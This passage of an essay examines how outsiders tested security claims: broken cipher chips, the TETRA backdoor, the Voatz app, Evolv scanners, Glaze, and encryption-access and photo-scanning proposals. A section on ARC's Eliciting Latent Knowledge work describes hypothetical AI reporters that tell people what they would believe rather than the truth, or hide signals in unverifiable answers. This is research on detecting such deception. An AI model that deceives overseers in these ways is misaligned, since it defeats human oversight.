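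On 18 July the court in Arnhem ruled for the university. According to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*, the court reasoned that a ban would have violated the researchers' freedom of expression, that they had acted with due care, and that any damage to NXP came from the deficient chip it had made. NXP's concern about harm was still serious, because it expected some customers to need years to replace their systems, and seven months' warning could not protect all of them. But those customers also needed to know to start replacing the cards, and NXP's early statements had given them little reason to hurry.

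In 2015, after the same university reported another attack, NXP advised against designing the card into "any security relevant application", according to *Security Statement on Crypto1 Implementations* (Grüll, 2015). NXP still offers a version of the card for sale, on a product page that directs customers with security needs to other products.

### TETRA police radio

TETRA is a European radio standard from 1995. Most of the world's police forces use it, as do many railways, pipelines and power companies. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published the standard but showed its four secret ciphers only to manufacturers and others who signed a confidentiality agreement. One cipher, TEA1, was intended for commercial users and for export, and was advertised as having an 80-bit key.

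Schneier recounts in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios* that three researchers at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue bought a TETRA radio on eBay and extracted its ciphers. They found that one of these, TEA1, reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. An attacker therefore had to search only about four billion keys, instead of a trillion trillion, and could do so in less than a minute on an ordinary laptop. *All cops are broadcasting*, by Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), presents what they describe as the first in-depth public security analysis of TETRA.

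Unlike the weaknesses in MIFARE Classic, this one was deliberate. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of encryption, reports that a Philips subsidiary designed TEA1 in 1996 and 1997, and that other members of ETSI's expert group evaluated it. The reduction in key length was part of the specification and clearly visible in the code, so the earlier reviewers knew about it. Users who relied on the advertised key length had no way of knowing about the reduction.

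Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the responsible ETSI group, defended the decision in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* (Zetter). He said export rules had required a weak key, the ciphers were private, and customers were responsible for checking that a product was secure enough for them. He agreed that this was difficult when they could not see the cipher. He also thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. That seems wrong, because the 1998 key-search machine could try about 90 billion keys a second, and a similar machine built for TEA1 would have tried every 32-bit key in about a twentieth of a second. The researchers also broke TEA1 on a laptop from 1998.

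Murgatroyd made a better argument about secrecy when he said that, apart from the weakened key, the vulnerabilities Midnight Blue reported were in TETRA's communication rules, which had always been public. One of these vulnerabilities could let an attacker with a false base station read and possibly forge messages, whichever cipher a radio used. Publishing the rules had not been enough to expose this flaw. The secret ciphers may have delayed its discovery because they made the complete system hard to test.

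ETSI learned of the findings in early 2022 and had amended the standard by the time Midnight Blue made them public in July 2023, but existing radios still needed updates or replacement. ETSI also created three new ciphers, which Murgatroyd said would remain secret because governments strongly recommended it. But ETSI later published all seven ciphers, and outsiders could then see that TEA4, another of the old ones, also had a key shortened to 56 bits, according to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*.

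In the 2023 interview, Murgatroyd recommended that users with high security needs add end-to-end encryption, a second layer that protects a message from one radio to another. Two years later, Midnight Blue reported on an end-to-end product that it had extracted from another maker's radio. One version started with a 128-bit key but reduced it to 56 bits. ETSI replied that an industry association had produced this extra layer and that it was not part of ETSI's own standard. The researchers could not tell how many organisations used the weakened version, or whether those organisations knew it was weakened.

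### The Voatz voting app

In 2018 West Virginia let some voters, mainly overseas, vote in the midterm elections through a phone app called Voatz. According to TechTarget, the company said that smartphone security and "the immutability of the blockchain" made this safe. A blockchain is a shared record that is hard to alter. Voatz had not published a formal description of its security model. By early 2020, about 600 people had voted with the app in several states, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can change votes in an online election app* (2020).

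In February 2020, Specter, Koppel and Weitzner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain*. They had reverse-engineered the Android app, which anyone could download. To avoid interfering with a real election system, they built their own imitation of the company's server. They concluded that an attacker who controlled a voter's phone could see or change the vote, and that one who controlled the server could change votes before they reached the blockchain. An attacker who could only watch the network might learn how someone had voted.

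Voatz accused the team of "untested claims" and "bad faith recommendations". It objected that the team had studied an out-of-date app and invented a server instead of connecting to the real one. The second objection raised a fair question, because safeguards on the real server might have stopped some of the attacks. Outsiders could not check this without access to that server's code.

Voatz and a foundation that funded mobile-voting pilots had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the whole system, including this code. In March, a month after the MIT paper, the firm confirmed its findings and reported many further problems, about a third of them serious. It described its work as the first white-box review of Voatz. Voatz had helped choose the firm and had given it the access the MIT researchers lacked, so the company could no longer plausibly blame the results on hostile researchers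 with an imaginary server. West Virginia had already decided not to use the app in its next primary.

### Legal threats

The MIT team reported its findings to the US government's cybersecurity agency, which passed them to Voatz without initially naming the researchers. The team said it feared retaliation, which was understandable because Voatz had reported suspicious activity during the 2018 election to state officials, and the FBI had investigated a University of Michigan student. In September 2020, Voatz told the US Supreme Court, in a case about the country's main computer-crime law, that researchers should need a company's permission to test its systems. The court interpreted the law more narrowly the next year, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith.

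Courts have disagreed about whether to block publication. In August 2008, a few weeks after NXP lost in Arnhem, Boston's transit authority obtained an order that stopped three MIT students from giving a conference talk about its fare cards, some of which used MIFARE Classic. Another judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended. In 2013 Volkswagen persuaded the High Court in London to block a paper, co-written by researchers from the MIFARE group, on a secret cipher in car immobilisers. The paper appeared two years later with one sentence removed.

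The rulings differed partly because the London judge doubted whether the researchers had obtained the cipher from a legitimate source. The Dutch court's approach still seems better when researchers have given proper notice, because a ban on publication cannot remove the flaw and leaves customers unable to judge their own risk. Even a threat that would fail in court can be effective, since a university may drop a project to avoid the expense, and the public would then probably never hear of the flaw.

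### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and other venues. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* reports that the company advertised that its Express scanner used artificial intelligence to detect all kinds of weapons while ignoring harmless items such as laptops and water bottles, and that it could cut staffing costs by 70%.

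Journalists could scrutinise Evolv's Express scanner without taking it apart because a sports-security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi had already tested it. The centre published a favourable report, but IPVM, a trade publication that covers security equipment, obtained a fuller, private version, which the BBC reported on in November 2022. The scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs, a result that the public report left out. Evolv said that it told customers about the scanner's limits in private, and that publishing them would help attackers.

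Twenty-four walk-throughs give only a rough estimate of the miss rate for such knives, which could plausibly have been from 22% to 63% if the walk-throughs were independent. Even a 22% miss rate contradicts a promise to detect all weapons. In October 2022 a student in Utica, New York, was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that had passed through one of the scanners.

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law on deceptive advertising, sued Evolv and announced a settlement the same day. The FTC had voted 5–0 to proceed. The order let certain schools cancel their contracts and barred Evolv from making false or unsupported claims about matters such as detection, false alarms or test results. Evolv replied that the inquiry was about its past marketing, not whether the scanners were useful.

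Both descriptions are largely accurate, because the FTC did not have to measure how often the scanners failed. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) explains that the FTC's first count accused Evolv of "false and unsubstantiated claims". An advertiser needs evidence for a factual claim before making it, whereas in security research a maker can usually keep making a claim until an outsider refutes it.

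### Glaze and related tools

Artists have complained that people use their pictures to train image-generating AI models to imitate their style. *Glaze* (2023) describes a free tool from the University of Chicago that makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it online. The changes are meant to make a model trained on the picture learn the wrong style. The tool is designed to defend against someone who collects an artist's pictures and uses them to further train a publicly available model. The developers did not release the program's code.

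In June 2024 a team that included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had earlier broken many image-classifier defences, tested Glaze and two similar tools. The team tried simple ways of cleaning protected pictures before training a model on them. It then showed people pairs of imitations, one from a model trained on cleaned pictures and one from a model trained on unprotected originals, and asked which was better. If people chose each kind 50% of the time, the protection had made no difference.

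*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reports that Glaze often failed even when the researchers did not clean the pictures. Glaze's original evaluation had claimed that imitators trying to get round the protection would succeed at most 10% of the time, though the comparison is inexact because that evaluation asked artists whether the imitations succeeded. The best single cleaning method raised the median score across artists further, to 40%. When the researchers could choose among four methods, most artists had no measurable protection left. Cleaning worked least well for artists whose style the model imitated badly even from unprotected pictures, so Glaze did not cause some of the remaining failed imitations.

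The developers released an update designed to resist the new attack, and pointed out that they had always warned users that Glaze was not a permanent solution. But an update cannot help with pictures that somebody has already downloaded. Those copies keep the protection the artist originally chose, so an imitator can wait for a better way to remove it.

In 2025 another group presented LightShed, a program that detects and removes this kind of protection. It recognised more than 99.9% of pictures treated with Nightshade, a tool from the Glaze team meant to damage models trained without permission. Shawn Shan, who led the development of both Glaze and Nightshade, replied that they were still worthwhile as a deterrent. That may be true if most people who collect pictures do not bother to clean them. But making imitation harder protects artists less than making it fail, which was the original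 claim.

### How long the flaws stood

The cases differ greatly in how long people relied on a measure before outsiders published its main flaw. Some of the starting dates are approximate.

| Measure | Available from | Flaw made public | Time | What outsiders used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clipper's access check | 1993 | 1994 | 1 year | A borrowed prototype |
| MIFARE Classic | 1994 | 2007–08 | 13–14 years | Cards, a microscope and cheap electronics |
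| TETRA's TEA1 cipher | About 1997 | 2023 | 26 years | A second-hand radio |
| Voatz | 2018 | 2020 | Under 2 years | The public app |
| Evolv Express | 2019 | 2022 | 3 years | An unpublished test report |
| Glaze | 2023 | 2024 | 15 months | The public program |

The two longest delays involved secret ciphers inside hardware. Researchers needed unusual skills to extract the ciphers, but then found serious weaknesses fairly quickly. This supports the argument that secrecy keeps friendly reviewers away. But six cases are too few to separate the effect of secrecy from other influences. Clipper and Voatz were politically controversial from the start, which attracted researchers, while few academics had reason to think about railway radios. The flaw in Needham and Schroeder's protocol also went unnoticed for seventeen years, even though the protocol was published.

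These periods also don't show when an attacker first found each flaw. Murgatroyd knew of no attacks on TETRA, but he accepted Zetter's point that an intelligence agency would not have announced one. People in several companies and governments had known about TEA1's short key since the 1990s.

### What case reports can and cannot show

A single case can refute a general claim. After Midnight Blue recovered a TEA1 key by searching 32 bits, no amount of successful use could restore the claim of 80-bit security. A detailed case can also explain why earlier checks had not protected users, and the reason was often not a lack of skill. Clipper's reviewers had postponed the part with the flaw. TETRA's reviewers knew about the short key, and Evolv's testers had recorded the missed knives, but the public did not hear from either group. Glaze is the only case where the designers had clearly looked for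 the right kind of attack but had not tried a strong enough one.

These six cases are all famous breaks, so they cannot show how often safety claims fail. Nobody knows how many other cards, radios and apps researchers have analyzed without finding anything worth publishing.

Midnight Blue noticed an odd component in another TETRA cipher, TEA3. A cryptographer told Zetter that it "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and predicted a published attack within about a year. After the cipher became public, *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3* examined it in detail. The researchers found another suspicious feature in how the cipher handles the key, but they could not turn it into a practical attack.

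## Criticism of proposals before they are built

Police forces and transport companies had used TETRA radios and MIFARE cards for years before outsiders found the flaws, and replacing the equipment was slow and expensive. A flaw is much cheaper to fix before a design is built. But critics have less to examine at that stage, because a proposal may leave out the details where a flaw is most likely.

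### Looking for one bad case

Suppose a bank fits its vault with two locks and gives each key to a different manager, so that no employee can rob it alone. Its rules require a manager who goes on holiday to hand their key to a colleague. Sooner or later, one manager will hold both keys without anyone breaking a rule.

A critic can find this problem without touching the vault. The critic states the requirement, assumes that the locks are perfect and everybody obeys the rules, and describes a situation in which the requirement still isn't met. One such case is enough, although a security proof would have to cover every attack of a defined kind. The case doesn't show how often the problem would arise, or that every two-key vault is unsafe, since the bank could fix the problem by changing its holiday rule.

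### The case against exceptional access

Critics have used this method for decades against exceptional access, which would let police with a warrant read encrypted data without the owner's help. The Clipper chip, whose access check Blaze defeated in 1994, was an early attempt. When the FBI's director and the British prime minister revived the demand, fifteen computer scientists and security specialists replied in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They complained that neither government had published a specification they could analyse, so they considered how exceptional access might work for a messaging service and for a locked phone.

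The first argument is that police access conflicts with forward secrecy. Many messaging services create a new key for each exchange and delete it afterwards, so a thief who steals today's keys can't read last year's messages. If police must be able to read those messages, somebody has to keep a key that opens them, and anyone who steals that key can read them too. Better programming would not remove this conflict. Modern systems also often use the same temporary key to hide a message and to show that nobody has altered it, so a third party who holds the key could forge messages as well as read them.

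Abelson and colleagues' second argument is that exceptional access would make systems more complex, and that complex systems have more flaws. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add and test the new features. Police would normally use them in secret, which would make testing harder. The best evidence is that the NSA examined telephone switches built to allow government wiretaps and found security problems in every one submitted. This is more informative than a list of disasters because it includes all the switches tested, although Abelson and colleagues don't say how many there were.

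Third, the stored keys would attract thieves. Engineers normally protect very valuable keys by keeping them offline or splitting them among several people, but police want access too quickly for that. Criminals and spies had already misused wiretapping systems. In 2004 and 2005, someone used the interception features of a Vodafone switch in Greece to listen to about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister. Vodafone had not bought those features, which had arrived in an upgrade without the auditing tools that might have revealed the misuse. The eavesdropping continued for ten months. In Italy, insiders at the main telephone company appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people over a decade.

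The group thought jurisdiction might be the biggest obstacle. If American police could unlock a messaging app, China could demand the same access for its own police, and the two governments would be unlikely to agree on who should hold the keys.

The forward-secrecy argument is the most general of these, since it applies to every known way of storing keys for a third party. But it mainly concerns messages in transit. A phone has to keep a usable key anyway, because its owner expects to view stored photographs for years. Locked phones are therefore an easier problem, and the most prominent later proposal dealt only with them.

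### Ray Ozzie's CLEAR

Ray Ozzie, who created the office program Lotus Notes and later became Microsoft's chief software architect, thought the critics had given up too early. He devised a scheme called CLEAR in about two weeks. The cryptographer Matthew Green describes its steps in *A few thoughts on Ray Ozzie’s “Clear” Proposal* (2018):

1. The manufacturer creates a pair of keys. It puts the public key, which can only encrypt, in its phones, and locks the private key, which decrypts, in a vault.
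2. Each phone creates a secret code that can unlock it, encrypts the code with the public key and stores the result.
3. Police who have seized a phone and obtained a warrant make it display the encrypted code, which they send to the manufacturer.
4. The manufacturer checks the request, decrypts the code in its vault and sends it back.
5. The police enter the code. The phone opens, and a special chip permanently prevents it from changing its contents or working as a normal phone again.

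The last step preserves evidence and stops police from secretly unlocking a phone and returning it. The scheme also works on one phone at a time and only for someone who physically has it, so it seems to rule out mass surveillance.

In January 2018 Ozzie presented CLEAR to about fifteen people at Columbia University. One of them, the cryptographer Eran Tromer, found a case in which the police and the manufacturer follow the procedure but a criminal gets the code. *Eran Tromer's Attack on Ray Ozzie's CLEAR Protocol* (2018) explains that the police have to trust a phone that may have come from a criminal. A criminal who has stolen somebody's phone could plant a decoy that displays the stolen phone's encrypted code. The police would obtain a valid warrant for the decoy, and the manufacturer would send them the code that opens the stolen phone. When the police entered that code into the decoy,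 the decoy would send it to the criminal.

The flaw is that nothing ties the encrypted code to the phone the police are holding, so the attack works even with a secure vault, working encryption and a genuine warrant. Tromer acknowledged that a criminal would have to repeat the attack for every stolen phone. He thought a combination of cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware might prevent it, but would add cost and complexity.

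Ozzie acknowledged the flaw but said he could fix it, according to a *Wired* article republished by Columbia Engineering. Steven Bellovin, who was in the room and had co-written *Keys Under Doormats*, was more troubled by how long the flaw had taken to find. He recalls in *Ray Ozzie's Proposal* (2018) that several well-known cryptographers had heard the scheme in May 2017 and missed the problem. Ozzie had been showing CLEAR to small groups since September 2016, under an informal promise of confidentiality. Publishing the scheme earlier would probably have exposed the flaw sooner.

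### The argument about the vault

Fixing the flaw Tromer found would not remove the risk of someone stealing the manufacturer's private key, which could open all the phones that relied on it. Ozzie replied that companies already protect equally important keys. Apple, for example, uses a secret signing key to certify its software updates, and anyone who stole it could put billions of users at risk.

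Ozzie's critics answered that a company uses a signing key rarely but would use an access key many times a day. As an invented example, if each use carried a 1 in 100,000 chance that somebody copied the key, a key used once a month would have about a 0.01% chance of theft in a year, and a key used 50 times a day would have about a 17% chance. Some ways of stealing a key don't depend on how often people use it, but the example shows why protecting signing keys well doesn't prove that a company could protect an access key. Green adds that a company can revoke a stolen signing key once it discovers the theft, whereas a thief could use a copied access key without anyone noticing. Ozzie suggested changing the keys periodically, so that the system would eventually recover even from an unnoticed theft.

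CLEAR would reveal misuse mainly through a chip that disables a phone after it is unlocked. Green doubted that anyone could build such a chip. Apple had spent five years developing a secure processor with a similar purpose, and by 2018 two companies were selling police tools to bypass it.

In *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework* (2018), Bellovin, Blaze and three other specialists then assessed CLEAR against seven of the eight questions that a US National Academies committee had drawn up for such proposals. They found that an owner could defeat the scheme by installing an app that added a second layer of encryption. They said the proposal was too incomplete to judge on several other questions, such as the risk of fraudulent requests and the effect on civil liberties. Ozzie had not explained how a manufacturer would recognise a genuine request from each of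 the roughly 15,000 police agencies in the United States alone. The group called CLEAR "a sketch of an idea" and thought it would be foolish to base a law on it.

That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't refute what Ozzie was trying to show. He told an engineer, "I'm trying to refute the argument that it can't be done." He said he had not attempted a complete legal and technical system, and he accepted that access by authoritarian governments was a legitimate concern. Bellovin and colleagues conceded that a safe system based on his approach was possible but did not find it plausible.

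### Whether Salt Typhoon confirmed the warning

In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers linked to China, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American phone and internet companies and might have reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The following month, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had copied some information covered by court orders. They had also taken customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

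This supports the 2015 argument that access systems attract powerful attackers, but it is weaker evidence that those systems caused the intrusions. The hackers had broken into the companies' wider networks, and the public evidence doesn't show how much less they could have taken without the wiretap systems. The intrusions also don't test a vault like Ozzie's, because American telephone companies generally handle calls they can already decrypt. The official advice that followed does favour the critics. In December the cybersecurity agency told people at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, the kind of service that exceptional access would weaken.

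### Scanning photographs on the phone

Some governments and companies have looked for a way to detect illegal material without storing a key. One method is client-side scanning, in which the phone checks a picture before encrypting or uploading it. Apple announced such a system in August 2021 to find known images of child sexual abuse. Its NeuralHash program would reduce each photograph to a short code, or hash, that stays the same even if somebody resizes the picture. The phone would compare this hash with a hidden list of hashes from child-protection organisations. Apple would be able to see the matching pictures only after an account had about 30 of them, and its staff would check them before making a report.

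Apple stated that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was below one in a trillion per year. It assumed that NeuralHash would wrongly match one innocent photograph in a million, which was more cautious than its own test results. If those errors are independent, the chance of getting the 30 false matches needed to flag an account reaches one in a trillion only in a library of about 5.8 million photographs. But the errors may not be independent, since 30 nearly identical pictures could all match falsely because of one coincidence. The human check would probably catch that case.

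The calculation also covers only accidental matches. NeuralHash was very reliable at avoiding these. When a software company searched a standard collection of about 1.4 million pictures, it found just two pairs of different photographs that matched by chance, out of roughly a trillion possible pairs. But the program was quite unreliable when someone tried to fool it. Less than two weeks after the announcement, a programmer extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhone software, and within hours another produced a meaningless grey picture with the same hash as a photograph of a dog. Somebody could perhaps use this technique to get an innocent person's account flagged.

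Apple replied that the version with the collisions was not final, and that a second, secret hash on its servers and human reviewers would stop colliding pictures from causing a false report. The collisions showed that a match was not strong evidence by itself, but they did not defeat the whole system.

Critics' more basic objection was that the design would work equally well with a list of banned political pictures. Apple promised to include only entries supplied by child-protection organisations in at least two countries, and to refuse government requests for anything else. These promises would protect users from one government acting alone, but not from two governments cooperating or from a law that forced Apple to comply.

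In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (October 2021), fourteen specialists, many of whom had worked on *Keys Under Doormats*, extended these objections to client-side scanning in general. They argued that criminals could study the program on their own phones and learn to evade it, while everyone else would carry a phone that governments could redirect to scan for other material.

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the intelligence agency GCHQ, replied in July 2022. They thought the debate had lumped together very different kinds of abuse and scanning designs. In their view, some kinds of scanning could be safe if, for example, several independent child-protection groups had to vouch for the list. They found no reason why client-side scanning could not work safely in many situations. This was a fair objection to the more sweeping criticism,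 but the officials were describing possible safeguards and had no finished system for outsiders to attack.

Apple postponed its plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023, one of its privacy executives gave reasons similar to the critics', saying that scanning everyone's stored data would give thieves new weaknesses to exploit and could lead to bulk surveillance.

Britain funded five prototypes for detecting abuse material around encrypted services. REPHRAIN, a British academic research centre, evaluated them against criteria it had first published for comment. When it released its findings in 2023, its director said the tools would compromise privacy at large and had no built-in safeguards against monitoring other personal communications. This was better evidence than an argument about scanning in general because the evaluators examined actual proposals. However, five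 early prototypes can't show what a more developed tool might achieve.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could have forced encrypted services to scan messages. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exempt end-to-end encryption. In November 2025 the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position that would let companies continue scanning voluntarily but would not require it. The dispute over the final law continued into 2026.

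### A prize for proposals about AI honesty

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, routinely searches for bad cases in its research. It studies how to make an AI model reveal information that it has worked out but doesn't show in its ordinary output. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with a vault that contains a diamond. An AI model called the predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible action, and the system picks the action whose forecast looks best to people. It might therefore pick one that lets a thief take the diamond and leave a fake in front of the camera. The predictor would probably have to represent the theft somewhere in its calculations to forecast that picture correctly.

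ARC looks for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train a second program, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" A "breaker" then describes a possible world in which the training produces a dishonest reporter. The builder can argue that this world is implausible or change the proposal, and the game continues.

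The most obvious proposal is to train the reporter on simple cases where people know the right answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. The breaker replies that two different reporters would score perfectly in this training, and nothing in it favours the honest one. The honest reporter translates the predictor's conclusions into plain language, while the other gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Their answers match whenever people can tell what happened, but if a thief leaves a convincing fake, the second reporter will answer that the diamond is safe.

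The breaker must describe a case where the reporter's answer is clearly wrong, on a subject as concrete as whether a diamond is in a room, and where the model has the information needed to answer correctly. The breaker doesn't have to show that the case is likely, because ARC wants methods that will keep working when AI models become far more capable. It fears that a method that works on today's models could later fail with little warning.

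In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered members of the public $5,000 to $50,000 for a method that could handle every counterexample already published. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries, of which 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Another 24 received honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

One winning idea, from Sam Marks, was to penalise a reporter whose answers change suddenly when the world has changed only slightly. In one example, a series of thieves each put a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, each faster than the last, until the tenth is too fast for the camera to catch. An honest reporter would describe the ninth and tenth thefts in much the same way, while one that copies human beliefs would switch to saying the diamond is safe. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores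 its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes its internal state but reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change suddenly.

ARC found counterexamples to the other main groups of winning entries too:

| Proposal | Case that could defeat it |
| --- | --- |
| Reward answers that help another AI model with a task | The reporter hides useful signals in answers that people cannot check |
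| Limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter can read | Working out what people will believe sometimes takes less information than finding the truth |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | The compression itself copies human beliefs and discards the rest |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor adopts a new way of representing the world, and copying human beliefs is the easier way to adapt |

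None of these proposals held up as a complete solution, but some were harder to rebut than others. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave prizes when its reply required a new pessimistic assumption about the world, and usually only honourable mentions when it didn't. Its reply to the compression idea was among the weakest, because ARC could not tell whether any computer could carry out the necessary calculation. ARC also found that most entries resembled ideas it had already considered, which suggests its own search had been fairly thorough, though people who had all read the same report may well have thought along similar lines.

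The contest doesn't show how often real training would produce a dishonest reporter. ARC said such situations ["may or may not come up in practice"]. If a method fails only in strange cases, an engineer might reasonably use it today, alongside other safeguards, while ARC looks for a better one.

### Numbers for confidence in safety arguments

Counterexamples can also test a method for judging safety. Makers of aircraft and medical devices often write a safety case, a structured argument that a product is safe enough to use. Several researchers have proposed formulas that combine an engineer's confidence in each part of the argument into a single number. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve such proposals in a 2017 paper. The proposers had usually supported their formulas with an example that gave a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered these examples and found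 that every formula could also give an implausible answer.

Suppose a machine has ten known hazards, and a formula averages the engineer's confidence that each is under control. Nine hazards score 99%, but nobody has done anything about the tenth, which could kill the operator, so it scores zero. The average is 89%. If the engineer lists 90 more minor hazards, all controlled as well as the first nine, the average rises to 98%, although the machine is just as likely to kill the operator.

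Multiplying the scores would correctly give zero here, but it would give only 37% to a machine with 100 hazards, each controlled with 99% confidence. An engineer could raise that score by describing the same hazards as ten broader ones.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods needed more validation before anyone used them to approve a critical system. The formulas were supposed to work for safety arguments in general, so even one clearly wrong answer is strong evidence against them. But it doesn't show that engineers make better decisions without a formula, since that would take an experiment.

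### What one counterexample proves

Tromer's case refuted the version of CLEAR that Ozzie presented at Columbia, but not every way of unlocking a phone. Stanford CIS (2018) lists four other proposals presented at a workshop that year, by Matt Tait, Stefan Savage, Mayank Varia and Ernie Brickell. Savage's design, described in *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018), stores a copy of the passcode in a part of the phone that the phone can write to but not read. Police would have to hold the phone for an extended period to retrieve the passcode. This design relies on different assumptions, so critics have to examine it separately.

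Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, calls work of this kind an active area of cryptography and argues that people who oppose exceptional access only on security grounds would have few arguments left if it succeeded. A person might still object that the state should not be able to read everything, even through a perfectly secure system, and no technical counterexample can settle that question.

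Critics can also set a standard that no system would meet. *Keys Under Doormats* ends with about two dozen questions, including who would pay if a fault exposed everyone's data and how a country would measure the effect on innovation. Lawmakers should want answers, but companies sold ordinary phones and banking systems without answering most of these questions. The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) accepts that, to some degree, exceptional access necessarily weakens security and its absence necessarily hampers investigations. The committee did not know enough about the size of either effect to weigh one against the other.

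A fairer test would compare a proposal with what police already do. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018) reported in *Op-ed* that in 2018 Grayshift sold police a $15,000 tool that could open 300 locked phones, or $50 a phone. They regarded such tools as a reason not to rush into a scheme like CLEAR. The *Wired* article drew the opposite conclusion. These tools depend on flaws that the phone's maker hasn't fixed, and criminals can exploit the same flaws, whereas CLEAR would at least require a warrant and leave a disabled phone as evidence. Critics reply that a maker can repair a flaw once it learns of it, but would have to protect an access key for as long as anyone used the phones. The critics' argument seems the stronger one when a key opens a billion phones, but weaker when the design has no such key.

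Events have since tested some of the predictions in these debates:

| Prediction | Result so far |
| --- | --- |
| FBI unit, 1992: within three years, at most 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible | Wrong. Police surveillance became more effective |
| *Keys Under Doormats*, 2015: access systems would attract hostile states | Supported by Salt Typhoon, but only for telephone networks |
| *Keys Under Doormats*, 2015: some companies would leave markets that demanded access | Partly right. In 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from new British users after a reported government order, but stayed in the country |
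| Bellovin, 2018: CLEAR probably had more flaws | Unknown, because nobody built it |
| Critics of Apple, 2021: governments would expand the list of banned pictures | Unknown, because Apple withdrew the plan |
| ARC, 2021: by the end of 2022, major progress on its problem or a clear sense of why it was hard | Doubtful. ARC had no solution by then and had moved towards a related approach |

The two unknown results illustrate a general problem with this kind of criticism. When critics persuade people not to build something, nobody finds out whether the critics were right, so we can't tell from the record how many good designs they have stopped.

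Supporters' figures need checking as well. Early in 2018 the FBI's director said the agency had been unable to open 7,775 devices the year before, and officials used that number to argue for exceptional access. In May the FBI admitted it had counted many of the devices more than once.

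## Experiments on how reviewers work

In a real review, nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers missed. Experimenters can solve this problem by planting flaws or measuring the right answer separately. They can then change something about the review, such as who pays for it or what the reviewers can see, and test whether the change affects how well the reviewers do.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

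The best experiment on independence concerns pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor, just as the makers of voting machines paid the laboratories that tested them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years. They made four changes:

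- They assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not shop around for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was probably too little to cover the cost of taking and analysing all the samples.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
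- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

The colleges also repeated some readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. At those factories, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, many of them only just below it. The new system cut such false reports by 80%, to about 6%. It also led factories to cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, polluted less.

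In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered, because every factory in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to depend on one another. Factories could still have bribed auditors who were paid more but not checked, and if factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have won customers even with checks in place. Some evidence suggests that linking pay to accuracy helped separately, but it does not come from random assignment, so auditors may have just been getting used to the checks. Testing every combination of the four changes would have taken 16 groups of about 30 factories each.

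The Gujarat trial's result is most relevant to technical review when a reviewer knows about a problem and has a reason to keep quiet. For example, the testers of Evolv's weapons scanner recorded the knives it missed, but their public report left this out. The result is much less relevant to honest reviewers who fail to notice a flaw. The Gujarat auditors could get the right answer by following a standard procedure, and a college could check them by repeating it. Repeating a security review is a weaker check because the second reviewer may miss the same flaw as the first. For an equivalent check, a client could plant a few flaws and count how many the reviewers report.

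### Experience and instructions

A doctoral thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, describes an experiment in which researchers hired 30 developers to read the code of a small web application with seven known security flaws. None of the developers found all seven. By the rule of three, probably no more than about 10% of similar developers would find them all.

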